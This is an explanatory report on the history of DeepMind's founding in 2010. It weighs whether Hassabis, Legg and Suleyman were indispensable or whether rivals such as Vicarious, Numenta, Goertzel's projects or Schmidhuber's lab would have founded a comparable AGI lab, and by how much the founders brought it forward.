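# Would an AGI lab like DeepMind have emerged without its 2010 founders?

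## DeepMind's founding and what it means to ask about a world without it

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that has belonged to Google since January 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. It became famous for programs that learned to play games, especially AlphaGo, which in March 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Its later program AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Several companies now pursue AGI openly, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but in 2010 it was a fringe ambition. That raises the question of whether a similar lab would have appeared without those three people, and how much later.

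### The lab from 2010 to 2026

*Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, from Britain's company register, Companies House, shows that DeepMind was incorporated on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited. The founders dropped that name on 15 November, the date usually given for the company's founding. Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and video-game designer who had finished a doctorate in neuroscience in 2009. He met Legg when both held research posts at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, and he knew Suleyman through family. Their slogan was to "solve intelligence" and then use it "to solve everything else".

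DeepMind's early money came from technology investors, including Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn. In December 2013 the company announced a program that had learned to play Atari video games. Google confirmed on 26 January 2014 that it had bought the company, for a price that press reports put between $400 million and $650 million. Companies House lists an attorney at Google's California headquarters as a director from 24 January, the day Suleyman gave up the post of company secretary.

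Google already had its own deep-learning team, Google Brain, which began in 2011. The two groups stayed separate for nine years. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 caught Google off guard, according to a news report carried by Euronext. In April 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged the two groups into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge.

None of the three founders still runs the lab day to day. Suleyman left at the end of 2019 and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. On 5 August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) told staff that Hassabis was handing over to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been at the lab since its early days and had started its deep learning team. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's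 parent company. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, does not have the title of chief executive. He still led the lab in late November, when he called reaching AGI first the company's "north star", according to a Chinese wire report, 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026).

So the goal has outlasted its founders' management, but that is weak evidence about who would have chosen it when it was unpopular. By 2026 the goal was popular, and the lab's main rivals were pursuing it with enormous sums of money.

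### AGI and deep reinforcement learning

Writers define AGI slightly differently. Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026) describes it as computers showing intelligence comparable to that of humans "across a broad range of tasks", which is a bit looser than the full range of tasks. Both definitions contrast AGI with AI built for one job, such as IBM's chess machine Deep Blue. The exact definition matters less here than in arguments about whether AGI has arrived, because DeepMind stood out in 2010 for declaring AGI as its goal at all.

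Its method uses a neural network, a program made of many simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number. Programmers give the network examples rather than writing rules for the task, and a training procedure makes small changes to the numbers until the outputs improve. A "deep" network has many layers of units, each passing its results to the next.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes. A program learning a game tries different moves and, over many attempts, comes to favour those that raise its score. Learning is hard because the program isn't told which move was right, and the reward often arrives long after the move that earned it.

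Deep reinforcement learning combines the two by using a many-layered neural network to choose the actions or estimate how much each is worth. Google DeepMind's website gives the example of DQN, the Atari program, which eventually learned 49 games from the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. Engineers could use the same learning program on one game after another without rewriting it, which looked like a small version of generality to people who wanted AGI.

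### What would count as a lab like DeepMind

In this report, a DeepMind-like lab is a well-funded research organisation that declares AGI as its goal and uses deep reinforcement learning as a main method. Most people who ask the question also have in mind DeepMind's backers, who did not demand products, and its place inside a large technology company from 2014. A lab could have some of these features without the others, so the answer can be different for the goal, the method, the type of funding and the corporate ownership.

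The corporate home is the easy part to explain without DeepMind's founders. Google would have had a serious neural-network lab without Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, because it already had Google Brain in 2011, three years before it bought DeepMind. In 2017 Brain produced the Transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's large language models. But according to Google DeepMind, Brain's original purpose was to explore how modern AI could transform Google's products and services. That is not a declared plan to build AGI, and Brain did not make its name with reinforcement learning.

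The declared goal is probably the feature most closely tied to particular people. A commenter under *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits Legg with popularising the term "AGI". Research methods are less tied to particular people, because any competent group can use a published method, whatever its members think about machines as clever as people.

DeepMind had less patient money than its reputation suggests. When Suleyman left, Hassabis (2019) thanked him in *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* for projects that cut energy use in Google's data centres, improved the battery performance of Android phones and optimised Google's app store. Those are products, or close to it, though the lab still published hundreds of research papers a year. Since the 2023 merger, it has largely lost the freedom that patient money gave it. Hassabis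 called the lab "the AI engine room of Google" in his farewell note to staff, and Kavukcuoglu's job includes the Gemini app, Google's consumer chatbot.

DeepMind itself therefore had all four features only from January 2014 until about April 2023. Before that it was an independent start-up, and afterwards it was the main supplier of AI to Google's products. The choice of definition can settle the question before anyone looks at evidence. Someone who insists on all four features will find almost no plausible substitute for DeepMind and conclude that the founders were indispensable. If a big company with a good neural-network team is enough, people can cite Google Brain as proof that such a lab was inevitable. A fairer test is to require the goal and the method together, which excludes Google Brain as it was in 2011 but admits an independent company or a non-profit.

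### Three different worlds without DeepMind

A counterfactual is what would have happened if one specified thing had been different and everything before it had stayed the same. "A world without DeepMind" is ambiguous because it could refer to at least three changes, which would have happened at different dates.

Suppose the founders never meet, perhaps because Legg takes a research post in another city and never gets talking to Hassabis. All three still have the same talents and much the same ambitions. Hassabis has still run a games studio and studied the brain, and Legg still takes AGI seriously, so either might find other partners or join someone else's company. This counterfactual therefore tests the importance of the combination more than that of any one founder. To learn how much Hassabis mattered, one would have to remove him altogether. The consequences of that larger change are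 harder to trace, because his earlier work in game design and neuroscience would disappear too.

Now suppose they meet and write their plan, but nobody funds it. The outcome depends heavily on when investors refuse. DeepMind had adequate money at the start, then came under growing financial strain until it sold itself to Google, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. A refusal in 2010 would leave three people with an idea and no staff. By 2012 there would already be a team of researchers who knew how to do the work, and a large company could hire them one at a time. The AGI company would be gone in both cases, but after a 2012 refusal much of its science might survive elsewhere.

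The remaining possibility is that the company exists and thrives as it did, but Google doesn't buy it. Nothing before January 2014 changes, so the Atari result stands. AlphaGo is less certain, since it ran on specialised chips that Google designed. This scenario is still ambiguous, because the lab would have been rather different depending on whether Facebook bought it, Musk bought it, or it stayed independent and looked for its next investor. *Book review* relates that Facebook offered more money than Google did, and that Musk also tried to buy the company.

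The question of a world without the founders is closest to the case in which they never meet. This is also the hardest of the three cases to answer, because if history changes in 2009, the only evidence left is what other people were doing and wanted at the time. A change in 2014 would still let us reason from DeepMind's staff, its published results and the rival bids.

### Replacement and pull-forward

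Arguments of this kind rely mainly on two ideas, replacement and pull-forward. A replacement is the person, firm or funder who would have done the same work if the actual one had been absent. Pull-forward is how many years earlier an event happened than it would have without a given cause. If something happened in 2014 and would otherwise have happened in 2017, its cause pulled it forward three years.

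The three-year difference changes how much credit, or blame, the founders get. In the example, the event would have happened anyway, so they are responsible only for the world having it in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and for whatever grew out of those extra years. The weak point is the 2017 date, which is an estimate, while the actual date is on record. An honest estimate would be a range of dates, with some chance that the event would never have happened.

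A lab that starts three years early does not necessarily bring AGI three years early. Progress may have depended on faster chips or more data, in which case the lab would lose some of its head start waiting for them. The early start could also bring AGI forward by more than three years if it drew rivals and money into the field.

A replacement lab might also do the same work with different priorities. If Facebook had built an equivalent lab in the same year, with equally good researchers but no interest in the dangers of AI, the pull-forward from DeepMind's founders would be zero. People who worry about those dangers would still say that the founders had made a difference. We therefore have to ask both when a replacement would have arrived and what it would have been like.

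### The answers people give

One common answer is that the lab depended on its founders. Biographers naturally assume this, and Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, builds a 480-page history of the company around Hassabis. Mallaby told a London audience that Hassabis is "the most interesting figure in AI" (Fortune, 2026), but that doesn't show he was irreplaceable. Hassabis gave more direct evidence in 2019, when he described the DeepMind of 2010 as a "tiny start-up working in a very unfashionable area". If few people wanted to do this work, few could have taken the founders' place. He was writing his own company's anniversary message, though, so he may have exaggerated its humble beginnings. He also doesn't say how long the area stayed unfashionable, and a similar lab founded in 2013 would still count as a replacement.

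Others hold that someone else would have built it. The commenter under *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* makes this argument about OpenAI, saying it isn't clear that its work was pivotal compared with what would have happened without it, and that people will pursue AGI for profit, power and status now that the topic is respectable. The argument is much weaker for DeepMind, because AGI was not respectable in 2010 and OpenAI's founders already had DeepMind as an example. Mallaby also leans towards thinking that a race to AGI was inevitable, though *Book review* is unconvinced and puts much of the blame for the race on Musk and on Sam Altman of OpenAI. Even if Mallaby is right, that does not mean a lab like DeepMind would have appeared in 2010.

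The third answer is that DeepMind hastened what was coming anyway. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this answer to critics who blame Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, for helping to start AI development. It grants that DeepMind, OpenAI and the early concern with safety sped up progress, but argues that they had other effects too. It then imagines a world where Yudkowsky never spoke to Hassabis or Altman and leading scientists never came to worry about AI. People there first learn about language models in a "productivity spring" of 2025. The models take over back-office work without years of hype, and nobody discusses catastrophe.

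ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the story implies that the public would have encountered this technology two or three years later than it did. This estimate carries little weight because the story is openly fiction and changes so many things at once that none of the delay can be attributed to DeepMind in particular. The story is more useful in suggesting that AI and worry about AI can be brought forward by different amounts. In its imagined world, the models arrive somewhat late and there is hardly any worry about them.

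The answer that the founders hastened the lab overlaps with the other two. Someone who thinks another group would have built it within a year and someone who thinks it would have taken until 2020 both believe that the founders hastened it, but they can disagree widely about by how much. In one forum exchange about how far the AI-safety community as a whole had sped up AI by helping to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the participants were unsure whether "quite large" meant something between six months and four years or more than a decade. A long enough delay would also have changed what kind of lab it was. A group that set out to build AGI in 2020 would have started three years after the Transformer, when large language models already existed, and might have seen no reason to begin with Atari games.

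## The case that the lab depended on Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman

Peter Thiel, who made the first large investment in DeepMind, thinks most entrepreneurs have only one company in them, and that Hassabis's was an AGI company. Mallaby repeated the remark with approval in Metacast's *Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), a podcast interview about his biography of Hassabis. At a launch event for the book, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby called Hassabis "sort of sui generis" (one of a kind) because he was obsessed with AI some fifteen years before it worked and was ready to start a company in England when hardly anyone there did.

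A fuller version of this view includes the other two founders. tianpan.co (2026), a long summary of Mallaby's book, credits Hassabis with the scientific vision, Legg with an unusually early grasp of what AGI could do to humanity, and Suleyman with practical sense and a concern for social problems. If each brought something that the others lacked and could not easily have acquired, DeepMind would not have existed had any one of them been missing.

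### How each founder came to the project

Hassabis grew up in north London, took up chess at four, and at 13 was the second-best player in the world for his age. As a teenager he wrote Theme Park, a computer game that sold millions of copies. His boss offered him the equivalent of more than a million dollars today to stay on, but he went to Cambridge to study computer science. In 1998 he founded a games studio, Elixir, whose main project was a game meant to simulate an entire eastern European state with about a million citizens. The version that came out in 2003 covered one city. According to tianpan.co, his engineers had learned that he wouldn't accept "no", so they kept promising things they couldn't deliver. Elixir closed in April 2005. Hassabis then began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), where he found that people with amnesia also struggle to imagine new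 experiences.

Some people who knew Hassabis think he planned all this. Charles Matthews, the Go master who mentored him at Cambridge, says that at 20 Hassabis already thought certain things had to be in place before he could go into AI at the level he wanted (Hodson, 2019, *DeepMind and Google*). Matthews even believes that Hassabis founded Elixir only to get management experience. That is hard to believe. Hassabis spent seven years on the studio, and it failed because he was so ambitious for its games, which suggests he wanted more from it than practice.

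There is better evidence that Hassabis chose his doctorate as preparation for working on AGI. In *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, a Kurzweil Library interview from 12 August 2010, he said he had decided in 2005 to move from the narrow AI of his games to AGI, and had studied neuroscience because it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". The interview came six weeks before the company legally existed, so DeepMind's success can't have affected his memory. But he was about to look for investors, and a coherent life story would have helped him.

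Legg took longer to reach AGI research. He trained in mathematics in New Zealand and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, according to a notice on The Lecture List (2009) for one of his talks. One of those employers was Webmind, the start-up of Ben Goertzel, who later helped him popularise the term "AGI". (The physicist Mark Gubrud used it first, in 1997, but Legg came up with it independently in 2002.) Around this time Legg read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. In 2000 he also heard a talk by Yudkowsky. His forecast led him to return to university in 2003, for a doctorate in Switzerland under the theorist Marcus Hutter.

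His thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is about agents that learn to do well in unknown environments. Its central example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined. AIXI considers every computable explanation of its observations so far, gives simpler explanations more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across them. No computer could run it, because the calculation never ends. But AIXI gave Legg an exact definition of a general learner, and it relied on rewards, as reinforcement learning does. After the thesis he won a research post at UCL's Gatsby unit, where he met Hassabis in 2009.

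Suleyman had no technical training. He left Oxford at 19, helped set up a telephone counselling service for young Muslims, and worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London. He then co-founded a consultancy that applied conflict resolution methods to social problems for clients including the United Nations. His best friend was Hassabis's younger brother, and Hassabis reportedly pitched DeepMind to him over a game of poker.

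### How researchers regarded AGI in 2010

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had often brought up AGI and its dangers with job applicants to see how they reacted, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He also said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had thought him "pretty crazy" for his forecast of AGI in 2028. Both changed their minds in 2023.

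As Legg tells it, Hinton and Bengio objected to the date. A scientist could think 2028 absurdly early and still regard AGI as a sensible goal, so the story is better evidence that Legg's confidence was rare than that his goal was rare.

The surviving records from the time are a little less bleak. On Halloween 2009 Legg spoke about machine superintelligence to 50 people at Birkbeck College in London (Wood, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, 2009). The following March, Oxford University was willing to host a seminar by Legg whose abstract openly promised "useful design insights for artificial general intelligence" (Oxford Martin School, *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence*, 2010).

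However, providing a lecture theatre costs much less than employing a team of researchers. As late as 2011, before DeepMind's success could colour his view, Legg wrote that serious study of AGI's risks would remain fringe until people believed they might live to see human-level AI. It seems that people could discuss AGI in public but could not make a career of it. This is a milder claim than Legg's later one, but it is enough to support the case that DeepMind depended on its founders, because a lab needs people to stake their careers on its goal.

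### Why Hassabis wanted a company

Legg had thought that a university could do the work, but Hassabis insisted on a company. AGI's low standing was a good reason to prefer a company. Academic research depends heavily on grants, and other academics judge the applications. If most of them thought AGI was crazy, a university group would have had to win over many skeptical academics, whereas a company needed only one or two rich people willing to fund an unpopular idea. A company could also put many people on a single program for years, which is difficult in a department where each student needs their own thesis.

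Hassabis still wanted to keep the attractive parts of a university. Hodson describes his idea of DeepMind as a hybrid, with the drive of a start-up and the brains of the greatest universities, and Google later added its money. The company's first office was in an attic across the road from UCL.

Legg could imagine alternatives to academia, though. In a 2009 blog post, he argued that the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned about the dangers of AGI, should stop betting on one carefully controlled design and become "a kind of AGI VC company" (VC means venture capital). It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and work on safety in the background. This wasn't a plan for DeepMind, because the institute would have funded teams rather than built AGI with its own. But it shows that Legg was already thinking about AGI in terms of investors and teams in the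 year he met Hassabis, and perhaps before they met.

Other people in the field had also thought of an AGI company. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a questionnaire that asked people at a 2009 AGI conference how likely harm would be if the first AGI came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company seeking profit. Hassabis's preference for a company was probably right, and it mattered, but somebody else could have had it.

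### From rare people to an irreplaceable lab

The argument for the founders is that very few people had all the qualities needed to start an AGI lab in 2010. They had to believe in AGI even if it hurt their reputation. They also needed enough scientific standing for good researchers to take them seriously, some idea of how to run a company, and the ability to persuade talented people to join one with no product. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman had these qualities between them, and they came together by luck. Hassabis met Legg through a postdoctoral job, and Suleyman was the best friend of Hassabis's brother. On this argument, the lab would have lacked something essential without any one of them.

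The first part of this argument is persuasive because multiplying small fractions gives a much smaller one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI researcher in fifty took AGI seriously, one in twenty had run a company, and one in ten was an exceptional recruiter. If these qualities were independent, only one researcher in 10,000 would have had all three.

The qualities needed to found such a lab tend to occur together. People who are good at persuading others, for example, are more likely to have started companies. More importantly, no one person needed every quality, because a team can divide them among its members, as DeepMind's founders did. What matters is how many possible teams of three or four had all the qualities between them, and there are far more possible teams than individuals.

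The list of requirements is also suspect because it is drawn from the people who succeeded, and anyone's career looks unique when described in enough detail. When Mallaby was asked at the Council on Foreign Relations why he had made Hassabis his central character, he pointed out that Sam Altman of OpenAI doesn't have a degree, let alone a Nobel Prize. Altman's case suggests that a founder of an AGI lab can do without scientific standing if his colleagues have it. But Altman could point to DeepMind's example, and a founder without scientific standing might have had a much harder time in 2010.

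There is more evidence for Hassabis's powers of persuasion. His colleagues at Elixir called him "the Jedi", and Mallaby relates that when a demonstration of their game crashed at the biggest games festival, he told such a good story that the game got its funding anyway. Ben Faulkner, once DeepMind's operations manager, told Hodson that Hassabis was "a bit of a magnet" for talent. *Book review* calls the Jedi comparison puzzling and finds no signs of such charisma, but people who worked for him are better placed to judge. Elixir also weakens the case, because the same gift led his engineers to promise the impossible, and an investor in 2010 would have seen a man whose only company had closed.

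Nearly all the testimony that the lab depended on its founders comes from people with some stake in that claim, speaking after DeepMind had become famous. Legg was a senior executive there when he talked to TIME. Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000% return, according to Hodson, and an investor may well prefer to think that he spotted a unique talent rather than a good idea that several people had. Mallaby relied on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. He also chose Hassabis because he could tell the whole history of modern AI through one life. They may all still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

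The 2010 business plan, which Mallaby obtained from Hassabis, is more valuable evidence. It predicted superhuman intelligence by about 2030 and already discussed agents, meaning programs that act on their own to carry out a task. This was two years before a neural network's win in an image-recognition contest made deep learning fashionable, so the plan establishes that the founders were early and meant what they said. It doesn't show whether anyone else had a similar plan.

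Hassabis and Legg's meeting at UCL was only partly luck. Both believed that neuroscience could guide the design of AGI, and the Gatsby unit was an obvious place for someone with that belief to go. Legg was also giving public lectures on the subject in London, where Hassabis lived. If Legg's grant had taken him elsewhere, they might still have met at a talk or at the Singularity Summit, a futurist conference in San Francisco where Hassabis spoke in August 2010. Meeting later could have delayed them by a year or two. Suleyman had known the Hassabis family since his schooldays, so he and Hassabis did not need a chance meeting by then.

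### Removing one founder at a time

The lab would almost certainly have appeared without Suleyman. Hassabis already had the goal and Legg shared it, and London had plenty of people who could manage an office and negotiate a contract. Few of them would have joined such a strange venture, but Hassabis needed only one, and he was good at persuading people. The lab's conduct might have been different, though. *Book review* describes Suleyman as the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google to agree to an ethics and safety board, though it also says he lacked the political skill for the role he wanted. A replacement chosen only for efficiency might not have pressed for a board.

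It is harder to say whether the lab depended on Legg. In the 2010 interview, Hassabis dated his decision to pursue AGI to 2005, four years before he met Legg. If he was telling the truth, the goal did not depend on Legg, and perhaps the scientific expertise did not either. David Silver, a friend from Cambridge who had founded Elixir with Hassabis, finished a doctorate in reinforcement learning in Alberta in 2009 and later led the work on AlphaGo. He would have been a natural scientific partner if he had been willing to leave academia for an unfunded company.

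It is less clear that a lab without Legg would have had the same method from the start. Hassabis told The Kurzweil Library that his approach was to find the brain's algorithms and rebuild them in software. His main example was a system for recognising images, and he did not mention learning from rewards. In his talk at the Summit two days later, he did say that the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep, which Hodson likens to the way DeepMind's later programs replayed their own experiences. Legg, meanwhile, was telling audiences in 2009 about a cut-down version of AIXI that could learn noughts and crosses, mazes and a simple form of Pac-Man without any built-in knowledge of good play. One program that learns many games from rewards is very close to what made DeepMind famous. Hassabis might have got there through his own love of games, or through Silver, but probably not as directly.

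Legg also knew the small community of people who cared about AGI. His thesis had won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, which ran the Summit, while Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak there. I can only guess whether Legg's name helped, but without him the search for money could easily have taken longer. I estimate that losing Legg would have delayed the lab by about a year, and that its staff would have thought less about the dangers of their work.

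The founder case is strongest for Hassabis, because without him there would have been no DeepMind. Suleyman came to the project through the Hassabis family, so he would not have been involved either. Legg had the goal and the theory, but he had never run a company and had been inclined to work in a university. He could have taken his ideas to somebody else's start-up, or continued lecturing until a wealthy listener made him an offer. Either way, he would have needed a partner who could raise money and recruit, and who was willing to look foolish. Goertzel was one candidate, since he believed in AGI and had run a company, but Legg had already worked for him and left.

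DeepMind would not have existed without Hassabis, but it is doubtful that it needed Legg, and it probably did not need Suleyman. Even the dependence on Hassabis shows only that these particular people would not have built the lab in 2010 without him. Legg expected others to try. According to Wood's record of his Halloween talk, given a year before DeepMind existed, Legg predicted that by the early 2020s "many research groups" would be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain. He may have been counting a group of his own among them, and enthusiasts often expect others to join their field sooner than they do. But if he was roughly right, the founders brought such a lab forward by at most about a decade, and probably by much less, because the first of these groups would have started well before there were many.

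## The case that another group would have founded one

In 2010, the same year DeepMind was founded, D. Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious, a San Francisco company that also aimed to build AGI. It had a similar interest in the brain and shared one of DeepMind's early investors. Other people had been working towards AGI for much longer. On this view, somebody would have built a lab like DeepMind before long, even if Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman had not.

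### Inventions that several people make at once

The general argument is old. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, often within a few years of each other. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once an invention's preconditions are in place, it is inevitable and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Once boats and steam engines existed, for example, somebody was bound to put an engine in a boat.

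The ideas, people and money needed to start a lab like DeepMind were available in 2010. Neural networks and reinforcement learning were decades old, a small community wanted to build AGI, and Silicon Valley had rich investors who liked strange ideas.

But a list of duplicate discoveries doesn't show how common duplication is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. Because the average project was presumably half finished, Clancy roughly doubles this figure and puts the risk of being beaten to a whole project at about 2.5%. A study of protein structures found that 2.9% had more than one independent discoverer. If a scientist dropped an idea and the chance of rediscovery stayed at 2–3% a year, the idea would more likely than not still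 be unpublished twenty years later.

Ideas that look important in advance attract more people, though. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy suggests that the yearly chance of someone else coming up with an important idea might be 10%, which cuts the risk of a twenty-year gap to 12%. At that rate, the odds of a replacement reach 50% within about six and a half years, compared with 27 years at a 2.5% yearly chance. Founding a lab is very different from publishing a paper, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

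According to Clancy, the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only in hindsight, since few people work on them. It is hard to say whether the idea of an AGI lab was one of these. Most AI researchers in 2010 saw little promise in it, but the few who believed in AGI thought it would be among the most important inventions in history. So a few people would have tried hard to start such a lab.

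Cold War mathematics offers some support for the view that the founders were essential. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up branches of Soviet mathematics that Americans, who had no such pair, largely neglected. Clancy says that the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. So a gifted pair can make a difference that lasts for decades. But the two countries' mathematicians had limited contact, while people interested in AGI in 2010 could read each other's papers and meet at the same conferences.

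### Vicarious and DeepMind compared

George had trained as an electrical engineer at Stanford and had already co-founded Numenta, a brain-inspired company, in 2005. Vicarious's aim was very close to DeepMind's. Phoenix, who became its chief executive, later called AGI "virtually the last invention humankind will ever make". *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) quotes this remark and notes that Vicarious registered as a "flexible purpose corporation", reportedly so that it could put social benefit ahead of profit.

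DeepMind's and Vicarious's methods also sounded alike at the start, because George, like Hassabis, wanted to copy the brain's algorithms in software. Lex Fridman traces George's work from Numenta's "hierarchical temporal memory" to Vicarious's "recursive cortical network" in his podcast episode *Dileep George*.

The recursive cortical network was a vision system built on a generative model, which represents how things in the world produce images. To read a distorted letter, such a system searches for the letter that would best explain the marks. Such a model should let the system learn from fewer examples and handle unusual ones better. Vicarious claimed, in a company description carried by IT World Canada, that its system trained faster and generalised more broadly than the usual AI methods.

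Vicarious and DeepMind both announced their first famous results in 2013. Vicarious had a program that could solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles of distorted letters that websites use to check that a visitor is human. DeepMind had a program that learned to play several Atari games. Solving CAPTCHAs was impressive, but it was a single task that required only perception, whereas the Atari program had to learn how to act in each game. By then the two companies had the same goal but very different ideas about how to reach it.

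Vicarious was well funded in these years. Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, was an early backer of both Vicarious and DeepMind. A reference page on Vicarious at EPFL, a Swiss university, records a $15 million round in August 2012, led by Good Ventures, the investment vehicle of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and others then led a $40 million round, and Jeff Bezos added more later. The total was $70 million by January 2015, according to *In development* (Mangalindan, 2015). On its website, Vicarious eventually put the total at over $250 million.

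The $250 million overstates how much money was available to an AGI company in 2010. Zuckerberg and Musk's round came in March 2014, two months after Google bought DeepMind. Both men had wanted DeepMind, so they may have invested in Vicarious because they had missed it. Only the money raised before the sale, well under a tenth of the total, can count as evidence about a world without DeepMind. Some of that came from Thiel, who was also funding DeepMind. Still, $15 million was plenty for a small research team in 2012, and Moskovitz's share of it did not depend on Thiel.

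Fitzgerald and colleagues placed Vicarious in a band of roughly 30 to 50 full-time staff in 2020. They placed DeepMind in the top band, for projects with 50 or more, but Google had been funding it for six years by then. The later gap in size is therefore weak evidence of what Vicarious might have become if Google had bought it instead.

Vicarious gradually became a robotics company. Phoenix told Mangalindan that he imagined robots cleaning up the Fukushima reactor and building on Mars, but the company's customers were firms such as Pitney Bowes, which handles mail and parcels. AGI stayed on the roadmap as the last step, after industrial robots and general-purpose robots. The company compared this plan with SpaceX launching satellites on the way to a colony on Mars. It was a sensible way to pay for a distant goal, but it meant that the engineers spent much of their time on industrial robots.

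In 2022 Alphabet's robotics software company, Intrinsic, bought Vicarious, which had been the company most like DeepMind in 2010. Intrinsic announced that Phoenix and most of the team would join it, while George and a smaller group would go to DeepMind. On his website, George says his research team joined DeepMind "to accelerate progress toward AGI".

Vicarious is strong evidence that neither the idea of an AGI company nor the money for one depended on DeepMind's founders, because a second team had the idea in the same year and found investors. But Vicarious was not a replacement for DeepMind, because it did not make deep reinforcement learning a main method. George kept to brain-inspired models for more than eight years after the Atari result showed that the method worked, so his team would probably not have developed it on their own.

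Without DeepMind, however, Vicarious might have turned out differently. It would have been the best-known AGI company, and researchers who went to DeepMind might have gone there instead. David Silver, for instance, could have brought reinforcement learning with him. But George was in charge of the technology and had firm views about the right approach, so a newcomer would have had to persuade him.

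### Numenta and Ben Goertzel's projects

Numenta is useful evidence because it can't have been a response to DeepMind. Jeff Hawkins, who had founded the handheld-computer maker Palm, started it in 2005 with Dileep George and Donna Dubinsky. Its system, hierarchical temporal memory, is based on a model of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, and learns patterns that unfold over time. The company says an approach based on neuroscience is the fastest way to general intelligence, which is close to what Hassabis was saying in 2010.

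Hawkins had a reputation, money and a five-year head start. But Fitzgerald and colleagues estimated that Numenta had only about 5 to 15 people in 2020, and it had produced nothing like AlphaGo. Hawkins also dismissed the risks of AGI, writing, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity." If Numenta had grown into the leading AGI lab, its staff would probably have worried much less than Legg did about what they were building. Vicarious was closer to DeepMind in its concern for safety, which it discussed at length on its website.

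Goertzel had been trying even longer. After Webmind, where Legg had worked for him, he led OpenCog, an open-source project that aims for general intelligence "at the human level and beyond". In 2017 he launched SingularityNET, an online market where AI programs from different developers can trade services, in the hope that general intelligence would eventually emerge from them. Fitzgerald and colleagues estimated that each project had roughly 15 to 30 people.

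Goertzel was ambitious and willing to look foolish, but his record shows how little those qualities achieve by themselves. His OpenCog project relied on volunteers and combined several different kinds of program, including logical reasoning, whereas DeepMind paid a team to work intensively on learning systems. Without DeepMind, Goertzel would almost certainly have kept pursuing AGI, but there is little reason to think he would have built a comparable lab.

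### Schmidhuber's lab and the companies of 2014

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has long claimed that DeepMind's early staff and ideas came largely from his neural network lab at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland. He is right about several of the staff. Legg wrote his thesis at IDSIA, and Daan Wierstra and Alex Graves, who co-wrote DeepMind's first Atari paper, had been Schmidhuber's doctoral students. His claim about the ideas is harder to judge. DeepMind also drew on Silver's training in Canada and Hassabis's neuroscience, and Schmidhuber often argues that other people's famous results began with his own.

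If Schmidhuber is right about both, much of what DeepMind needed already existed in Lugano, and another company could have hired the same people. This makes a replacement more likely. But he would still have to explain why his own group, which had the neural networks, the reinforcement learning, some of the people and an interest in AGI, remained an academic group while DeepMind's founders offered those researchers a company.

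Schmidhuber co-founded a company, NNAISENSE, in 2014. It applied neural networks to industrial inspection and control, and it had a director of artificial general intelligence. Of the companies here, it came closest to sharing both DeepMind's goal and its kind of method. But Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a report that Schmidhuber started it to stop other companies from poaching his researchers. DeepMind had hired several people from his lab, so NNAISENSE may have been partly a reaction to DeepMind. Without DeepMind, Schmidhuber might have felt less need for a company, or more of his former students might have been available to join one.

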